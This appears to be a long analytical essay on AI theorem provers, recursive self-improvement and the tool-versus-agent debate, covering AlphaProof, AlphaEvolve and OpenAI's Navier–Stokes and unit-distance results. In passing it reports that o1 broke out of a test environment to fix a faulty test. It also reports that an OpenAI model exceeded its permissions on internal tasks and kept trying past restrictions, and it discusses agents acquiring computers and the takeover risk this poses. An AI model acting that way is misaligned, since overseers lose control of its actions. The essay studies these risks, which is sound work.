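The 9% figure is probably too high. It assumes that AI had almost no effect on productivity in February 2025 and that Anthropic's engineers were right when they later estimated a fourfold gain. The index rose 16 points between those dates, and 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold estimate very likely exaggerated. They also cite a survey by the research organisation METR in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Gains of that size over the same 16 points would put f between about 0.14 and 0.29.

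Another of their inputs could raise the estimate of f. They assume that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms both triple each year, but one of the estimates they list has efficiency growing tenfold a year. If that were right and the other numbers stayed the same, each increase in research effort would have about twice the effect, and f would be about 1.2. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would lower f. So the available data don't firmly place f below 1, although the lower productivity estimates would keep it there even with tenfold growth.

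### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Klainerman sees AlphaEvolve as much more modest than the self-improvement that people fear. He accepts that nobody has to approve each change it tries, but people still choose the objective and decide how to measure success. He compares this to attempts to create a living cell from simple chemicals. Chemists have made many of the parts, but reactions that work separately can interfere with one another when combined, and nobody has yet made a complete cell that sustains itself.

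AlphaEvolve's record supports this. Engineers chose the kernel, the scheduler and the circuit as targets, wrote the evaluators and deployed the results. None of the reports describes AlphaEvolve choosing a weakness in Gemini to work on, or training a successor and repeating the process.

But the lack of autonomy does not determine how strong the feedback is. People could go on choosing every objective while AI made their research so productive that f exceeded 1. A fully automated laboratory, on the other hand, could run out of easy improvements and slow down. Cunningham and colleagues stress that automating all of AI research would not guarantee a self-sustaining acceleration. Klainerman's argument is therefore stronger against the idea that AlphaEvolve is already driving such an acceleration by itself than against the idea that people and AI together could produce one.

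Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but appears to be getting stronger. They argue that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth shows that OpenAI finds the models useful, but it is only an indirect measure of how much they speed up research.

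They also give reasons why the feedback might stall. Testing new ideas takes computing power, and better models may need more data. A program that already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed can at most double its speed. When AI improves one part of training quickly, the remaining parts take up more of the total time and limit further progress. This could produce what they call a growth spurt, in which f rises above 1 for a while and then falls.

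*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a similar threshold in a model that also includes delays. Its "reproduction number" is how much an improvement helps later research, divided by how much harder further progress has become. Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 10%, only 60% of that benefit reaches the next generation of models, and further progress becomes 8% harder. The number is then 0.06/0.08 = 0.75, which is below the threshold of 1, so the effect fades. Spending more on computers or researchers can speed up progress without changing this ratio. Rapid progress therefore does not prove that AI is driving its own improvement, and the feedback could pass the threshold before anyone noticed.

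Passing that threshold would not necessarily cause a sudden explosion either, because a new model has to be developed before each improvement can contribute to the next. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a development cycle of one year, the extra progress would take at least 3.8 years to double. Shorter cycles would reduce that time.

Companies can also strengthen one another's feedback. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own improvements and get another 0.5 from each other's, the combined number is 1.1. In Burtsev's model, the pair would then sustain an acceleration that neither would sustain alone. Improvements can spread this way through published methods and open-source copies such as CodeEvolve.

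Takeover risk also depends on which abilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect any early acceleration to be mostly in tasks that software can check, such as mathematics, games and programming. Models could become much better at designing efficient algorithms without improving as much at persuasion or political strategy. They would still be useful for hacking. A fast acceleration would also leave less time to develop safeguards. The gap between narrow and general ability might also close. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system working only to raise benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn new tasks from far fewer examples.

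## From specialised provers to general agents

AlphaEvolve could save Google computing power because it ran on general language models that had knowledge of chips and programming. General models now do much of the work in theorem proving too, whereas AlphaProof, a leading prover in 2024, worked only in Lean. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which it credited to thousands of AI agents that ran code and sent one another messages.

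The safety of narrow provers matters only if developers keep building them. Writers on AI risk have argued since at least 2012 about whether developers will keep building AI tools or move to agents, and mathematics now provides some evidence.

### Programs that only make suggestions

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) criticised the institute, now called MIRI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can take it or ask for another. Both kinds of program start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. A tool then displays that action with its likely consequences, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the execution and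 leave the execution out, and that the resulting program would have no reason to trick anyone.

Karnofsky also answered some objections. If a tool needed more data, it could report which data it needed and why, and people could decide whether to collect it. Self-improvement could stop after a set number of rounds and deliver a new tool. Some people might still build an agent to gain power over their rivals, but he saw this as a reason for security measures against those people, who would be unlikely to adopt anyone's theory of safe agents.

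Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) objects that "show the user a plan" is easy to say in English but hard to program. The program would need to understand what the user wants, model the world, find good plans without trying them all, and explain the plan it chose. If it selects explanations for their effect on the user's beliefs, it is already choosing actions by what they do to a person. If it doesn't, people may have to take on faith answers such as a DNA sequence for a protein that supposedly cures cancer.

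Theorem proving avoids most of these difficulties. The formal statement, if correct, specifies what the user wants, the rules of logic replace a world model, and the kernel checks the proof, so the user doesn't have to trust an explanation. The remaining difficulty is the search, which Yudkowsky illustrates with Rubik's Cube. Computer scientists took about 30 years to show that 20 moves are always enough to solve it and sometimes necessary. They studied the puzzle's structure and wrote new programs to exploit it. A system that outdid them would also need to do original research, which is a much broader skill than following a fixed search procedure.

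Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, went further in a 2021 response to Carlsmith's report, writing that "good" versions of theorem proving and programming were "a hair's breadth away from full AGI" (artificial general intelligence). This fits Yudkowsky's view that people prove theorems with the same mental equipment they use for everything else. But Soares excluded "bad" versions, which makes the claim hard to test, because anyone who holds it can say that a narrow prover, however successful, was not good in the required sense.

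In early 2022, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote that a gold medal by then might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff in AI capability from 30% to 50%. He did not expect to learn much from it about the nature of intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for theorem proving.

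### Why agents might win anyway

Even if tools are possible and safer, people may prefer agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern gives an economic reason and a technical one.

The economic reason is that people are slow. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. In "advanced chess", where a person and an engine play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

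Proof checking has the same structure. Suppose a prover takes one hour to find an argument and a mathematician takes nine hours to read it. An infinitely fast prover would reduce the total only from ten hours to nine. If Lean checks the proof in a minute instead, an infinitely fast prover would reduce the total from 61 minutes to one. A reliable checker improves safety by catching errors, but it also removes one of the main reasons to keep a person involved at every step.

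Gwern's technical argument is that choosing actions improves thinking. Suppose a system has ten approaches to a theorem that each take 100 hours to work through. A fixed procedure that tries them all takes 1,000 hours. If the system can tell after ten hours on each that eight are hopeless, it can drop those and finish the other two, for a total of 280 hours. A system can also choose which examples to learn from, when to look something up and how long to keep going. Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by declining to act, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting is a bad idea.

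Much of this agency is harmless. AlphaProof gained a lot from choosing which tactics to try, but all its choices concerned Lean. Gwern replies that no sharp boundary separates an algorithm from its environment, and that an algorithm can do more as it models and controls more of the layers in between. For a prover, the next steps might be searching the literature, running numerical experiments, writing better software and starting more copies of itself. All of these would help with hard theorems, and all require more knowledge of the world outside mathematics. The last step is acquiring more computers, at which point Carlsmith's concerns apply in full.

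A short post, *Tools want to become agents*, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. When people ask a tool for the best plan given their resources, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to let it act. The argument does not apply to a proof, since a proof is not a plan, but it does apply to the question of how to find one. In 2026, one very good way to find a proof was to set thousands of agents to work.

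In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not the developers want this. They cite OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of a test environment to repair a faulty test. They also note that companies build agents on purpose, because customers want them.

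### Two alternatives to a general agent

Eric Drexler argued that a superintelligent specialist could know only mathematics. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a broader alternative, in which advanced AI is a large collection of services that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might design a circuit, another might test it, and others might develop new services. Together they could do anything a general agent could, including AI research, without any single system pursuing a long-term goal of its own. In mathematics, one service might propose lemmas, another might prove them, and a third might check the result.

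Drexler does not claim that this removes the danger of agents, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as taking their importance for granted. The post adds that the methods used to build a system with no knowledge of the world could also produce a general agent if applied to data about the world. It does not treat this as a reason to avoid research on tools, because methods for building safe agents carry the same danger.

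Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" combines a world model, which proposes theories to explain observations, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions and gives each answer a probability. The designers want it to have no lasting goals and no built-in awareness of its own situation. It would be broader than AlphaProof because it would know about people and computers, but it would not plan to affect them. In Carlsmith's terms, it would have the capability and much of the knowledge but not the planning.

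One intended use of the Scientist AI is to supervise agents. When an agent proposed a command, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the command would cause serious harm. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, the operators would block a command with an estimated probability of 1 in 500. Gwern's technical argument is a real challenge to this design, because a system that can't choose its own experiments may learn more slowly than one that can. The designers could let it recommend experiments to people, much as Karnofsky suggested for data, but this would slow it down in the way Gwern describes. The mathematical record is weak evidence about which effect is larger, since none of the systems compared below is a Scientist AI.

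### The 2025 Olympiad

Before the July 2025 Olympiad, specialised systems were ahead of general models because Google's had earned a silver-medal score the year before. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* notes that the best general models could solve only two of the six problems in that spring's US Olympiad, a similar contest.

The general models caught up within months. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported solving five problems for 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. Both systems wrote their proofs in prose, without Lean, and within the human time limit. OpenAI said that its experimental model had no internet access or other tools and that the company had not used a method specific to the Olympiad. Google's entry was a version of Gemini Deep Think, a general model, with extra training on theorem proving. Google also gave it good solutions to other problems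 and some hints about Olympiad questions.

Harmonic's Aristotle also reached gold-medal level, with proofs in Lean. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* describes it as a model fine-tuned for proof search, with a tree search like AlphaProof's and a separate informal reasoning process. The informal process suggested lemmas, and Lean confirmed the finished proofs. Aristotle was specialised in its training and purpose, but it did not rely on formal search alone.

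General and specialised systems performed about equally well at the Olympiad. This shows that a competitive prover no longer needed an architecture built around Lean, but not that general systems are better provers. A commenter on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* argued that a good score was weak evidence of general intelligence, because AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry had already done well with methods that worked only for mathematics. The commenter also doubted that OpenAI's model had acquired its skill without any training on proofs.

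Specialised training continued to help on formal contests for a while. Seed-Prover 1.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, was trained to use tools such as Lean and solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam. But one of the two systems with a perfect score, the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent, used an existing general coding agent that its developers had connected to Lean without training a special prover.

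### AlphaProof Nexus and open problems

Contest problems have known solutions that can be found in a few hours. Open problems are a better test, and many developers chose those posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind more than a thousand questions.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) records what its author believes to be the first Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously without earlier literature to draw on. Aristotle, a specialised prover, produced a first proof. GPT-5.2 Pro, a general OpenAI model, then supplied a further argument, which Aristotle turned into a formal proof on 6 January 2026. Another user had Aristotle simplify the result. Because the proof existed only in Lean, the author then worked with ChatGPT to extract a readable explanation from it.

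Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, released in May 2026, combined them more closely. A general language model writes ideas and proof fragments in Lean, Lean reports the errors, and the model tries again. AlphaProof, which had been the whole prover in 2024, became an optional tool for the model. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that the system solved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted (about 2.5%), including two that had been unsolved for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences (about 9%).

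The Decoder puts the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means $300 for each of the 353 attempts, the whole run cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine solutions. That is still cheap for research results, but the per-problem figure understates the cost of a solution because it excludes the failed attempts.

*谷歌 AI 框架 AlphaProof Nexus 攻克 2 道悬置 56 年数学难题*, a report by 故渊 (2026) on a Chinese technology site, lists the four versions of the agent that the developers compared: a basic version, the basic version with AlphaProof, the basic version with an evolutionary search, and the full system. According to a blog post by ypyl (2026), *DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus Solves 9 Open Erdős Problems Using Formal Verification*, the basic agent, which only alternated between the language model and Lean's error messages, reproduced all nine Erdős solutions. AlphaProof was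 therefore not essential to any of them. This does not prove that AlphaProof was useless, since it may have made some solutions cheaper, and the developers already knew their system could solve these nine problems.

Lean did much more for Nexus than for the Olympiad models. Its error messages guided every attempt, and it saved experts from reading thousands of failed proofs. People still did some of the work. Aarhus University reports that one of its mathematicians, Gergely Bérczi, picked suitable problems, checked the solutions and helped write them up in ordinary language. Someone also has to state each problem formally. *LEAP* (2026), which describes a similar framework, credits Moritz Firsching with providing formal statements of all the Erdős problems it used.

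General agents have also overtaken at least one specialist at formalising long proofs. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised all seven target theorems from two research papers, proving 258 lemmas and theorems in the process. The same team gave both papers to Aristotle, the only commercial Lean agent they could access, and it failed on each after tens of hours. The comparison is limited because the team designed its own system for this job. Aletheia, which uses the general model Gemini Deep Think, had already proved one of the theorems in prose, and Lean was used afterwards to confirm the proof.

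*ProofCouncil* (2026) divides the work in a similar way. Its agent proved a result about how fast a quantity h(n) grows, and Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, translated most of the proof into Lean. The Lean version establishes that h(n) grows roughly like √n. A sharper bound on how far h(n) can exceed √n has only an informal proof, which readers still have to judge themselves.

Aarhus University describes the strongest systems, both formal and informal, as agents built around leading general models. One likely reason is the breadth of those models' training data. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* suggests that Aletheia's strength may be its broad knowledge, which would help with questions that span several fields. A prover trained only on formal statements has no access to the millions of pages of mathematics that nobody has formalised.

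### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as air and water. Mathematicians had asked for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that such a flow can break down, and released a written proof and a version in Lean.

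In the proposed solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force sets it moving. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* describes the result as a vortex that spirals inwards while stretching along its axis. Its centre shrinks and speeds up without limit, although the total energy stays finite. The force has to remain smooth throughout, because otherwise the breakdown would be built into the force itself.

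OpenAI has disclosed an unusual amount about the scale of the work. Willison, a programmer quoting the company's account on his weblog, reports that OpenAI began on 1 September and tried every open Millennium problem and a few others. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* adds that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. The company then deployed roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. They sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or about 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent. The proof was complete about 88 hours after the first agents started.

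Unlike AlphaProof, the system was not a specialised prover. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling the underlying model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its general flagship. The agents worked in groups, sent one another messages and could run code. Lean mattered mainly at the end, when GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours formalising the result, so the search itself does not seem to have depended on a proof assistant. The formal version does not exactly match the written paper.

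The agents were less independent than their number suggests. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says OpenAI's mathematicians directed them. The company also started the effort after hearing rumours of other people's progress. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had used AI to solve a related problem about the Euler equations. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI concentrated on solutions with an outside force after learning of their work. OpenAI denies the allegations. If Buckmaster is right, people made one of the most important decisions, which was where to look for a solution.

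Buckmaster and Alpöge's experience shows that, with Lean, people can accept that a result holds before anyone understands why. Lean confirmed their proof when the explanation written by the language models was barely readable, and the two then worked through it step by step to find out why it was true. This is convenient in mathematics, but it would be less comfortable if the theorem concerned the security of a computer system and its statement had left something out.

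The Navier–Stokes system is much less like a narrow tool than AlphaProof in the ways that matter for takeover. It could do exceptional research, it planned over several days, and its agents could run code. A general language model of this strength could also answer Carlsmith's test questions for strategic awareness. AlphaProof's safety depended largely on what its search could not represent, whereas the safety of 10,000 general agents depends on what they are trying to do and how well their operators confine the code they run.

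The effort also resembles Drexler's picture in some respects. People set the task, the agents divided it among themselves, a different model did the formalisation, and the work had a natural end. But the parts were themselves general systems, and a general agent keeps all its abilities when it is given a bounded task.

On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written manuscripts, including some that make claims about three more Millennium problems. Klainerman warns that the importance of these claims depends first on whether the proofs are correct.

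### Whether mathematical training carries over

The evidence above concerns what general models can do for mathematics, but the third route to harm depends partly on whether training on mathematics makes a model better at other things.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), by Maggie Huan, Yuetai Li and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence. It tested more than 20 openly available, reasoning-tuned models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as science questions, programming and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics improved little elsewhere, and some had become worse at other tasks.

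Those models differed in many ways, so the team also ran a controlled experiment. They trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, using two methods. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for each correct answer, while supervised fine-tuning trained it to reproduce worked solutions written by a larger model. Both methods improved its mathematics. The version trained by reinforcement learning also improved on other kinds of reasoning and kept its general skills, while supervised fine-tuning often damaged those skills.

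Huan and colleagues then examined the models' internals to find out why. Supervised fine-tuning had greatly changed the internal representations and word choice, even on tasks unrelated to mathematics, while reinforcement learning had changed them much less. This makes sense because a model that learns from its own successful attempts only has to make some of its existing behaviours more likely, whereas a model that copies another has to adopt the other model's style throughout.

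If a hypothetical model's score rose from 40% to 60% in mathematics and from 50% to 55% in science, its relative gains would be 50% and 10%, so a fifth of the improvement would have carried over. If the science score fell to 45% instead, the transfer would be negative by the same amount. The phrase "mathematics transfers" can therefore describe anything from slight to nearly complete transfer.

Other experiments suggest that the benefit depends on the model's earlier training. Zhoujun Cheng, Shibo Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled 92,000 problems from six fields. Models improved easily at mathematics, programming and science, which are all common in the text that models first learn from, even when they were trained on a different field. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, simulation and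 questions about tables only when they were trained on that same kind of problem. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that when smaller Qwen models were trained on mathematics, code and puzzles, the fields sometimes helped and sometimes interfered with one another.

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 percentage points on a mathematics test after training with correct rewards, and 21.4 points after training with random ones. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had. Other model families showed no such effect. When reinforcement learning on mathematics improves a Qwen model at other tasks, it may also be bringing out existing skills rather than creating new ones.

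None of these experiments directly tests the mechanism in the Leiden Declaration. They mostly rewarded correct final answers, not complete proofs checked by Lean, and the models were small by 2026 standards. Their tests also covered programming and science but not persuasion, political strategy or hacking, the skills that matter most on Carlsmith's list. The results support a modest version of the third route, in which reinforcement learning on mathematics can improve related kinds of reasoning in a model that is already general. There is no comparable evidence that it could turn a narrow prover into a general agent, and a prover that has never encountered human language has no such skills for the training to bring out.

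### Possible but neglected

The record from 2024 to 2026 supports Gwern's prediction in practical terms. The strongest results on open problems came from general models that could use tools, and the one direct comparison inside AlphaProof Nexus suggests that the specialised component wasn't needed. Mathematics is also a hard test of his view, because exact statements and automatic checking make it about as favourable to narrow tools as any field could be.

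But the systems that lost were not narrow in Drexler's sense. AlphaProof was trained on public code, and Aristotle relied on informal reasoning. Minimo was confined to mathematics, but it was a small experiment. Nobody has compared a strictly mathematical prover with a general agent on equal budgets, so the record doesn't show that the narrow design would have lost, and it is even weaker evidence that such a prover is impossible.

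The shift to general provers is also poor evidence that good theorem proving requires general intelligence. The best provers are now general, as Soares's claim would predict. But companies were building general models anyway, to write software and answer customers' questions, and would have tried them on mathematics whether or not theorem proving and general intelligence were closely related. AlphaProof's silver-medal result is weak evidence against the claim, though Soares could reply that AlphaProof was one of the "bad" versions.

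Cost explains the pattern better. Google put a lot of computing into AlphaProof, which only proves theorems. A general model costs far more to train, but revenue from its other uses covers that, and connecting it to Lean adds very little to the cost. It also gets better at mathematics with each improved release. So a developer needs a special reason to build a narrow prover, such as having a formal-proof product to sell or wanting to keep knowledge of the world out of the system. Harmonic has the first reason, and so far hardly anyone has acted on the second.

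This is more hopeful than if a strictly mathematical prover were impossible, because a government or laboratory that wanted one could pay for it. The buyer would probably have to accept a weaker system, at least at first, or find a way to supply the mathematical literature without the rest of human writing. Until someone does, the systems that prove the most important theorems will also write code, search for software flaws and help with AI research.

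## The general model that disproved the unit distance conjecture

An earlier OpenAI result allows a closer comparison between a general model and a specialised prover such as AlphaProof. In May 2026 one of the company's internal models disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Two months later OpenAI described how the same model had behaved on other work.

### Pairs of points one unit apart

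The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Three points can form an equilateral triangle with unit sides, so all three pairs count. Four points can form two such triangles that share a side, so five of the six pairs count. For large n, a square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs, because most points have four neighbours one unit away and each pair involves two points.

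Paul Erdős, who posed the problem in 1946, found that shrinking a grid can increase the number of unit distances in it. In a grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edges has 12 others at a distance of 5. Four of them lie along the rows and columns, and eight lie 3 steps one way and 4 the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these distances into unit distances, so their number rises to about 6n. Each point away from the edges has 24 others at a distance of √325, because 325 equals 1² + 18², 6² + 17² and 10² + 15², so shrinking the grid by a factor of √325 gives about 12n unit distances. Larger grids have room for distances that occur even more often around each point.

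The improvement grows very slowly. Erdős's grids give about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some fixed number C, and the exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. In 1984 three mathematicians proved that the count cannot grow faster than n^(4/3), so the true exponent was between 1 and 4/3, and most experts expected it to be 1. Erdős eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

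On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a disproof showing that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangements of n points have at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The original proof gives no value for δ. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the proof and gives a value of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of that paper's nine authors, then found a much larger value in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) gives Sawin's exponent, 1 + δ, as 1.014114. At that rate, the guaranteed number of pairs per point doubles only when the number of points grows by a factor of about 2 × 10²¹. Nobody will ever draw an arrangement that large, but any fixed δ above zero refutes the conjecture because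 it was about growth in the long run.

### How the construction works

A point with coordinates (a, b) can stand for the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. If a and b are whole numbers, the number is called a Gaussian integer. Two points are one unit apart when the difference between their numbers has absolute value 1, so the aim is to find a set of numbers with many such pairs.

Prime numbers supply them. Among the Gaussian integers, 5 is not prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). These factors are mirror images, so they have the same absolute value, and dividing the first by the second gives a number with absolute value 1, (3 + 4i)/5. This is the 3-4-5 triangle again. Erdős's method amounts to keeping the Gaussian integers and using more and more primes. Each new prime adds choices but also requires a larger grid.

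The AI proof keeps a fixed set of primes and changes the number system. It uses a sequence of number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions much as the Gaussian integers extend the whole numbers. A field's degree measures the size of the extension. As the degree grows, the same ordinary prime can split into more factors, and every mirror-image pair of factors adds choices. In the simplified proof, the single prime 101 is enough.

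The numbers in such a field can be treated as points in a space with many dimensions. The construction takes the points in a bounded region and projects them onto a plane so that no two overlap. In the fields that the proof uses, a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them. Adding it therefore moves a point only a short distance in each coordinate, so most points stay in or near the region and keep their partners at distance 1.

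A made-up example shows why the exponent stays above 1. Suppose each step up in degree multiplies the number of points by 100 and the number of partners per point by 2. After f steps there are n = 100ᶠ points with 2ᶠ partners each. Since 2 is about 100^0.15, each point has about n^0.15 partners, and the total number of pairs grows like n^1.15, with the same exponent however large f becomes. The actual figures are far less favourable, but the reasoning is the same.

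The hard part is finding fields of ever higher degree in which other quantities don't grow fast enough to cancel the gain. Number theorists already had a tool for this, a 1964 theorem by Golod and Shafarevich. Sawin explains that geometers were unlikely to use it because replacing the Gaussian integers with any single larger field and letting the region grow gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters. The improvement appears only when the degree keeps growing. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He also thought of letting the degree increase, but considered this a "very scary dynamic" that often fails.

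### Checking and later work

OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to examine the proof. It approached Daniel Litt because he knew the relevant number theory, and he writes that he quickly convinced himself the proof was correct. The shortened argument in Alon and colleagues is only a few pages long, and Victor Wang suspects that people would have been less willing to check the details of a longer one.

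Lean has since confirmed most of the argument. *Beyond the Library* (2026), which presents a system for formalising research papers, describes a 14,831-line Lean version and compares it with an independent one of about 33,000 lines by a system called Aleph Prover. Both assume the same two older results, so Lean has checked that the disproof follows from those results, but not that the results are true. The team behind the shorter version compared their formal statements with the original sources by hand.

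Mathematicians quickly built on the construction. Public discussion of the best possible exponent began the day after the announcement, and *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) is part of the resulting effort to improve the exponent. Senger published an unfinished attempt from earlier years to lower the upper bound of 4/3. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted the main technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture.

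How impressive the result is depends partly on how hard it would have been for people to find. Timothy Gowers misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture, which he found much more disturbing than a disproof. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, and guesses the hints here would be fairly short. One of them is to look for a counterexample. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the mathematicians who studied the solution could have found one themselves with similar effort, but nobody had a reason to bring them together. Both still regard AI as increasingly important to research, and Gowers would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

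### The model and its other tasks

OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning system. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems, and had not trained it specifically for mathematics, aimed it at this problem or built software around it to search through proof strategies. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, according to Alon and colleagues, and people then used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to improve the explanation. OpenAI later said it had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods.

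In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the same model had exceeded its permissions during internal tasks other than the unit distance proof. It also disclosed that the company had paused access to the model and later restored it in limited form.

The same model also contributed to AI research. In a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, it found a better schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much the small model changes at each step. Six later record entries cite its method. This is a modest example of the third route to harm. As with AlphaEvolve, the improvement came from knowledge of programming and machine learning, not from a theorem.

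### Compared with AlphaProof

AlphaProof and the general model both search for a proof over a long period, and both work towards a goal that someone else can check. The general model differs from AlphaProof in what it knows and what it can access.

| | AlphaProof | OpenAI's general model |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Tries tactics in Lean | Tries ideas in written reasoning |
| Persistence | Two to three days on a hard Olympiad problem | Long runs without supervision |
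| Checkable goal | A proof that Lean accepts | A proof that experts could read, and later formalise |
| Knowledge of computers | Possibly some traces from its training text | Enough to program and run experiments |
| Tools | Lean | General software tools in internal use |
| Access to other systems | None needed for its task | Some of the company's systems in internal use |

Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, writes that it moved quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, mostly attempts at a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the crucial idea. AlphaProof similarly explores many branches and concentrates on those that look promising.

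AlphaProof faces only mathematical obstacles, which its operators always want it to overcome, so it never has to decide whether to obey a rule. An agent on a computer network can also run into limits that someone has set on purpose. It then has to judge whether to overcome an obstacle or respect it, and greater skill at solving problems does not guarantee that it will judge correctly.

The general model may not have needed its tools or its access to other systems to disprove the conjecture, since the proof is a text that draws on published mathematics. A laboratory could run the same model on mathematics alone, without a network connection or the ability to execute code. That would remove much of the opportunity for harm. But the model would still have knowledge about computers and people, which AlphaProof's search had no way to use, so the protection would come entirely from the operators'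 restrictions.

### Telling a system never to give up

The mathematician Xiaoyu He says that mathematicians tell such systems never to give up. They have good reason to. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, attributes the unit distance result partly to "superhuman levels of patience" with ideas that people would have dismissed. Tsimerman likewise thinks that AI systems may be able to explore difficult areas for longer than mathematicians without becoming overwhelmed.

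Some researchers have built this instruction into their software. In early experiments for *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents write formal proofs in Lean, agents often reported failure after using only a small part of their budget. The researchers added a rule that rejected these early reports and made the agent continue. The rule helped some models much more than others. GPT-6 Astra had to continue 13 times and found a proof in 12 of those cases, while Opus 4.8 had to continue 134 times and never found one. Across all nine models, 118 of 835 forced continuations (about 14%) ended in a proof.

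Persistence is nearly always the right policy in mathematics because failed attempts do little damage. If each attempt at a proof has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 87%. A checker rejects the failed attempts, so they waste only computing time. Now suppose the task involves real computer systems and each attempt has a 1% chance of breaking an important rule. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one such violation is about 63%. A system that is fairly safe over a single attempt therefore becomes unsafe over a long run, even if it behaves the same way on each attempt.

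OpenAI similarly says that persistence gives a model more opportunities for unwanted actions. But a model that has learned to keep trying could also become more willing to go around a restriction. The July disclosure fits both explanations. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, whereas this one often kept trying. It may have had a stronger tendency to persist, or the earlier models may have been less capable and run out of ideas sooner.

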